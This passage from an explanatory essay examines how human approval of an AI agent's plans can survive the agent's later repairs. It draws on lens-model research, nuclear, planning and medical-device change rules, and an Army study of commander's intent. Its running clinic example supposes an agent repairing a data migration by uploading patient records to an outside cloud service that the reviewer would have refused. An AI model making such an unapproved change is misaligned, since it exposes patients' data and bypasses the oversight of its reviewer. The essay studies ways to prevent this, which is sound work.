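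The weighted sum leaves much less of people's accuracy unexplained than of their judgments. With R_s at 0.80, it accounts for 0.80², or 64 percent, of the variation in judgments. The other 36 percent includes inconsistency as well as useful knowledge, and on average most of it didn't improve accuracy. Replacing people with the weighted sums that imitated them would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, though the gain for experts would have been only 0.01.

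This is evidence against assuming that unwritten judgment is always valuable. If it is mostly inconsistency, an executor gains little by trying to preserve it. But the averages probably understate its value, for several reasons. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many papers that didn't report it. Most of the studies were done in laboratories, often with only two or three cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews of this research didn't properly correct for problems such as measurement error.

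A correlation also barely reflects rare disasters. Suppose the clinic's reviewer has unwritten knowledge that matters for only one plan in 500, which would send patient data to an outside company. Using that knowledge would hardly change the correlation between the reviewer's judgments and the outcomes, even though it would prevent the worst outcome.

### What a study of plan approval would need

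The lens model requires an outcome to compare with each judgment. For a deadline, the outcome is whether the plan finishes on time. Appropriateness has no separate outcome, because the judgments of people who know the setting define the standard. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that compared one person's judgments with another's, so their averages don't cover this case.

If a second reviewer's ratings replace the outcomes, the equation splits the agreement between the two reviewers into a part that the written properties explain and a part that they don't. Suppose two clinic reviewers rate the same plans and their ratings have a correlation of 0.7. For each reviewer, a weighted sum of the written properties has a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, and the two weighted sums have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The written properties then explain 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.32 of the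 0.7 correlation, which leaves 0.38. More than half of the agreement would come from something other than a weighted sum of the written properties.

Such a study would also have to avoid the problems that make refusals hard to interpret:

- **Plans that lack what planners normally supply.** If every plan keeps patient data in the clinic, the ratings can't reveal whether reviewers care. Researchers would have to include otherwise similar plans that send it out.
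- **Repeated plans.** Showing a reviewer some plans twice would separate inconsistency from stable preferences.
- **Graded ratings from each reviewer on many plans.** A simple yes or no gives less information, and the lens studies used an average of 88 judgments per person.
- **More flexible rules.** Reviewers may share a way of combining written properties that a weighted sum can't represent, and this would look like unwritten judgment.

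Even a careful study of this kind would miss the double charge in the payment case, because two reviewers who haven't read the logs would agree on the wrong plan. To find requirements that neither reviewer knows about, researchers would have to carry out or simulate the plans and see what goes wrong.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence on refusals comes from three open-source software projects, and the evidence on plan review comes from small spreadsheet tasks. The lens studies cover a wider range of judgments, but they are about predicting outcomes rather than giving permission. None of this research covers people who approve a plan for a clinic, a factory or a building site and then let an executor repair it. The side-effect rates from tests of office agents are not a substitute, because they measure what agents did rather than what reviewers would have refused.

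The unwritten share may well be higher in other fields. Software projects have unusually thorough automated tests, so reviewers in fields with fewer formal checks may have more to judge for themselves. In medicine or social work, a plan may also depend on relationships and local customs that nobody has tried to put in a specification.

Unwritten judgment could instead matter less in other fields than in software. Maintainers work with accepted code for years, so they have reason to refuse a working change that is hard to read. Nobody has to maintain a one-night plan for moving records, so its reviewer may have fewer such objections. In heavily regulated fields such as construction, written rules cover much of what a reviewer cares about, and many refusals may concern rules that someone failed to check. The METR study's figure of about 43 percent therefore can't serve as an estimate for these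 fields, or even as a lower or upper limit.

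## Ways to keep unwritten properties when a plan changes

The clinic's agent had permission to repair the plan but no way to tell which repairs the reviewer would refuse. The clinic could have dealt with this in five ways:

| Response | Kind of property it suits best | Would it have kept the data in the building? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the property down at approval | Expressible in modelled variables | Not as a formal rule, because the model doesn't track location |
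| Add variables to the model | Depends on a variable the model lacks | Yes, with a rule about location and a correct description of every action |
| Return to the reviewer | All three | Yes, if the reviewer notices where the data would go |
| Permit only agreed kinds of change | All three, indirectly | Yes, unless the list is too broad |
| State the purpose behind the plan | A judgment with no agreed defining condition | Only if the purpose mentions privacy |

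### Writing the property down at approval

A written rule works best when the model can already express the property. For example, the rule "The old database keeps every record until staff have checked the copy" uses only quantities that the clinic's model tracks, so planning software could reject any repair that breaks it.

The main drawback is the time this takes the reviewer. To find rules worth writing, the reviewer could ask, for each feature of the plan, whether the plan would still be acceptable without it. If each of the clinic's five steps has six features, that makes 30 questions, most of them about things that don't matter. The reviewer may still miss the important question. Someone who has only seen the clinic copy records to its own disks may not think to ask about copies elsewhere.

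A rule can also be too narrow. "Don't upload the temporary copy to a cloud account" leaves the agent free to email it. No fixed rule will always match the reviewer's judgment on questions such as whether a late-night message is acceptable.

If the reviewer had written "patient data stays in the building", the planning software couldn't have checked it, but an agent that understands ordinary language might have obeyed it. The sentence would have been worth writing, though the clinic would have been relying on the agent's understanding without a formal check.

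### Adding variables to the model

The clinic could add the location of every copy to its model, along with a rule that all copies stay in the building. Software could then check a property that the model couldn't represent before, and measures of side effects could include changes in where the copies are.

But planning software treats an unlisted effect as no effect, so an incomplete description of the cloud upload would still let it pass.

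The clinic could reverse this assumption for a few important variables. The software would treat a missing entry as "effect unknown" and reject any plan containing an action with an unknown effect on one of those variables. The cloud upload would then fail the check even if nobody had thought about where it sends data.

This default takes more work. In a model with 40 kinds of action, each protected variable needs 40 entries, and a missing entry blocks harmless repairs until someone fills it in. The default also doesn't prevent wrong entries. Overlooking the cloud company's backups would matter for a rule that allows an upload if the agent deletes it by morning, though not for a rule against all outside copies.

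More variables don't settle questions of appropriateness, such as which text messages are acceptable.

### Returning to the reviewer

An executor that asks the reviewer before making a repair can benefit from judgments that nobody knows how to write down. Asking is therefore the most direct way to protect appropriateness. It can also protect the other two kinds of unwritten property, if the reviewer notices what the repair would change.

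A list of changed steps is often not enough for that. The warehouse robot's changed turn and the Hyatt Regency's changed rods both looked like small edits, but their consequences were large. A useful request therefore has to include changed effects. For the clinic, it might contain:

| Part of the request | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Changed step | Step 2 writes the temporary copy to cloud storage instead of the local disk |
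| Changed effects | An outside company will hold a copy of every patient's records, and the move will finish at 05:00 instead of 04:30 |
| Unknown effects | The agent hasn't established whether the company will keep backups after the agent deletes the copy |
| Alternative | Moving the records in two halves keeps them in the clinic and finishes between 05:00 and 06:00 |

An executor has to look beyond the model for other effects of a change, because comparing the model's predictions for the two plans won't reveal them all. In the clinic's case, that comparison would show only the 30-minute delay. The executor should also list the questions it couldn't answer.

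Even a full description may not help if the reviewer doesn't know why an effect matters. In the online shop's case, the request would also need the evidence from the payment logs.

Asking also takes time and attention. If the clinic's reviewer is asleep, the agent needs a safe way to wait, such as putting the old database back into service and trying again the next night. This would delay the work by a day but keep the clinic's data in the building.

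Suppose the reviewer would refuse 2 of every 100 repairs and spends three minutes on each request. If the agent asks about every repair, the reviewer spends five hours on 100 requests to find 2 bad ones. The reviewer would be tempted to approve requests without reading them carefully.

Even with a single request, people can miss requirements. In Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study, participants discovered more requirements from the agent's results than from its plans. Each participant reviewed the plan for only one task, so the study doesn't measure how attention changes over a long series of requests.

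Regulators have also found that they can require approval for too many changes. Before 1999, operators of US nuclear plants needed advance approval for a change that might make an accident even slightly more likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then relaxed this rule, explaining that strict readings of the old wording had placed a significant burden on the industry "with no clear safety benefits" (NRC, 1999).

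### Permitting only agreed kinds of change

An executor can ask less often if the reviewer agrees in advance to certain kinds of repair. The clinic's list might include retrying a failed step, waiting up to 30 minutes and moving the records in batches. The cloud repair isn't on this list, so the agent would have had to ask.

A list like this can protect properties that nobody has identified. The reviewer doesn't have to foresee the cloud repair or mention privacy, because the agent needs permission for anything that isn't listed. However, the agent will sometimes have to stop and ask permission for a harmless repair that the reviewer forgot to include.

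The protection fails if an entry is too broad. "Use other storage if the disk is full" would permit using either the cloud account or the drive that holds last month's backups. An entry can also suit most situations but not all. "Text patients if the booking page goes down" sounds reasonable for daytime outages, but it would also permit texting patients at 3 a.m.

Regulators face the same problem when someone wants to alter a nuclear plant, a building or a medical device that they have already approved. Three regimes draw the line in different ways:

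| Regime | Change that avoids a full new approval | What the test relies on | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Needs no change to the plant's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria | Mostly judgment, with some numbers | The operator |
| Planning permission in England | Is "non-material" | Judgment | The local planning authority |
| AI-enabled medical devices in the US | Is described in an authorized plan and follows its test procedure | A list, with test criteria set in advance | The manufacturer |

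### Nuclear plants: judgment with some numbers

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to what that report describes. An operator can make a change without approval if it leaves the technical specifications in the plant's licence alone and meets none of eight criteria:

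- Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction, that the report already covers.
- Two concern new possibilities, namely an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result.
- One concerns the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material.
- One concerns departures from the report's methods of analysis.

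The operator has to record why none of these applies and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

Whether an increase is "minimal" is usually a matter of judgment, and the NRC doesn't require a calculation. But it did give a numerical test for radiation doses. An increase is minimal if it uses no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit, and the new dose stays within a separate guideline for that type of accident.

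The NRC's examples include two changes that affect the dose to the thyroid from a fuel-handling accident. The legal limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the guideline is 75:

| Dose before | Dose after | Increase | Largest increase allowed | Is approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 25 | 65 | 40 | 27.5 | Yes |

The second change needs approval even though it results in a lower dose than the first. The test therefore limits how much a single change can raise the dose without approval, as well as the resulting dose.

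The 10 percent figure is hard to defend on principle. An NRC advisory committee wrote that it "lacks sufficient justification", although NRC staff and the industry both agreed to it.

A series of changes could also use up much of the margin, because the NRC judges each change against the plant as it currently is. Suppose a calculated dose starts at 25 rem, with a limit of 300 rem and no separate guideline. If each change uses 10 percent of the remaining gap, seven changes would use just over half of the original gap.

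Other parts of the test don't depend on a dose. In draft guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2000) treats any loss of redundancy or separation between safety systems as more than minimal. If an operator calculates the likelihood of a malfunction, the draft requires approval for any change that would more than double it.

For digital equipment, operators can use engineering judgment to decide whether one software fault could disable several systems. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) bases that judgment on the design, the quality of the design process and operating experience. The guidance doesn't allow this approach for replacing the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency.

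The rule used to include an explicit test for a reduced "margin of safety", but nobody had defined the term clearly. NRC staff found that they and the operators interpreted unclear parts of the rule differently. In 1999, the NRC acknowledged that specifying exactly which margins should trigger a review was difficult, and it adopted criteria that protect important margins indirectly, such as the one about barriers.

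A version of the 10 percent test would have sent the clinic's cloud repair to the reviewer, but only by luck. The original plan had 90 spare minutes, so the test would have allowed a delay of at most 9 minutes, and the repair added 30. The test would also have stopped the repair that used a slow external drive in the clinic, but could have passed one that used a faster cloud service.

The criterion about new types of accident would have caught the cloud repair for a better reason. Under the original plan, a breach at an outside company couldn't expose the records from that night's move. The NRC accepts that it is useful to ask whether the safety report would include an accident if someone wrote it today. This question resembles the counterfactual test for tacit properties, and it depends on the executor recognising the new danger.

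In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A calculated risk could make decisions more consistent, but it covers only the events and harms someone included in the calculation.

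### Planning permission: judgment about the whole scheme

In England, a developer can ask to amend an approved building scheme without applying for new planning permission if the amendment is "non-material". The law doesn't define this term. According to the government's guidance, *Flexible options for planning permissions* (2014), an amendment that is non-material in one scheme may be material in another.

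Even for a minor change, the developer has to return to the reviewer, but this route is quicker. The local planning authority has to agree that the amendment is non-material, and it normally decides within 28 days. The application costs £46 for a householder and £309 for other developments, according to Planning Portal, an online application service.

The authority has to consider each amendment together with any earlier non-material amendments to the same scheme, which helps prevent small changes from adding up to a large one. An executor could likewise compare each repair with the plan the reviewer originally approved, as well as with the latest version.

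An authority may still overlook properties it wasn't asked to assess. A change to a building's entrances might be non-material for planning purposes but make it harder to escape from a fire. Planning Portal's *Applications for a non-material amendment of an existing planning permission* warns that some non-material amendments may affect fire safety. Authorities can choose whether to consult the Health and Safety Executive, which can advise on fire safety but not on whether the change is material.

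A similar procedure at the clinic would have sent the cloud repair to the reviewer, who would have refused it. But the clinic would need an answer within minutes, and the reviewer would need to consider privacy as well as the schedule.

### Medical devices: a list with tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes to AI-enabled medical devices when they seek approval for the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

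- A description of each modification that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the modifications, including acceptance criteria set in advance.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The August 2025 version replaced this guidance and keeps the same three parts. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed modifications without another submission if it follows the protocol.

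Suppose a company makes software that detects skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on new images, provided that the new version detects at least 95 percent of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. If a retrained version detects only 93 percent, the company can't release it under the plan, even though retraining is a permitted type of change.

Under the 2024 guidance, failing a predefined test is an example of a deviation from the plan. A significant change that isn't in the plan probably needs a new submission. Manufacturers can still make minor changes that would never have needed one, so someone has to judge which unlisted changes are significant.

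The FDA's approach requires more work at the start, because the manufacturer must describe and justify changes that it may never make. The acceptance criteria protect only the properties they measure. In the skin cancer example, the retrained software could pass its test and still be much slower or harder for doctors to understand. The FDA's review of benefits and risks is meant to catch such problems in advance, but it depends on the reviewers anticipating them.

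The clinic could have approved a short plan of this kind. It might have let the agent move the records in batches if the disk filled up, provided that every record arrived and the move finished by 06:00. The plan would not have included sending the records to an outside company, so the agent would have needed new permission for the cloud repair, even though that repair passed both tests.

### Stating the purpose behind the plan

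A reviewer can also explain what the plan is for, so that the executor can choose sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. This could help with judgments that have no agreed defining condition. If the agent is told that the clinic wants to avoid alarming its patients, it may decide against sending a 3 a.m. message about the booking page.

Armies have long used this approach. In the US Army, a commander's order includes a short statement of intent, which gives the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinate officers should be able to use it when the original plan no longer applies.

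In an experiment published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck tested how well this works with four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare for a counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, which they presented to the battalion commander.

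The company commanders then had to respond to two unexpected situations. In one, they could no longer carry out their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statements of intent contained enough information to guide them in both situations. Each battalion commander first described the response they expected, and later judged how well the company commanders' decisions matched it.

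With 16 company commanders and two situations each, there were 32 decisions:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Matched the battalion commander's intent | 11 |
| Matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| Judged to match, but substantially different from what the battalion commander had described | 3 |
| Did not match | 15 |

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions as matches, or 53 percent. Without the coincidences and the substantially different decisions, the rate falls to 34 percent.

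The higher figure may be more relevant to approval, because a reviewer can accept a repair that differs from the one they had in mind. Some of the 15 decisions that didn't match may also have been acceptable, since the battalion commanders compared them with their own responses. But the three coincidences are not evidence that the company commanders understood the intent.

Company commanders who had worked for their battalion commander longer weren't noticeably better at matching that commander's decisions, although the time ranged from a week to 21 months. Those whose decisions matched had specifically referred to the statement of intent, while the others generally hadn't. Some company commanders stuck rigidly to their original mission, and some disagreed with their superior about the meaning of terms such as "delay".

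The experiment was small and didn't compare these orders with orders that lacked a statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. Its match rate also can't be applied to AI agents, which may be better at checking every line of an instruction and worse at understanding a setting. The experiment does show that experienced people with a shared professional background can misunderstand a purpose even after someone explains it to them.

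A statement of purpose can also leave out the properties that need protecting. The Modern War Institute advises commanders to state one essential objective and the reason for it. It calls the order "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers" confusing because the two priorities compete. A statement that follows this advice makes the main goal clear but may not mention the harms the commander wants to avoid.

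At the clinic, the purpose might have been "move the records tonight so that doctors can use the new server in the morning". The cloud repair achieves this, so the agent would have needed to know the reason for a particular detail, such as "we use the local disk so that nobody outside the clinic can read the records". The reviewer could have explained this only after noticing that the detail mattered. If the agent had chosen the disk for its speed, its own record of the reason might not have helped.

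Based on the experiment, Shattuck recommended a training exercise in which the commander and the subordinates separately explain what they would do in several unexpected situations, then compare their reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether this training improves later decisions, but a clinic could try it with little effort before approving a plan. If the reviewer had asked the agent how it would handle a full local disk, the agent might have proposed using the cloud while the reviewer was still there to object.
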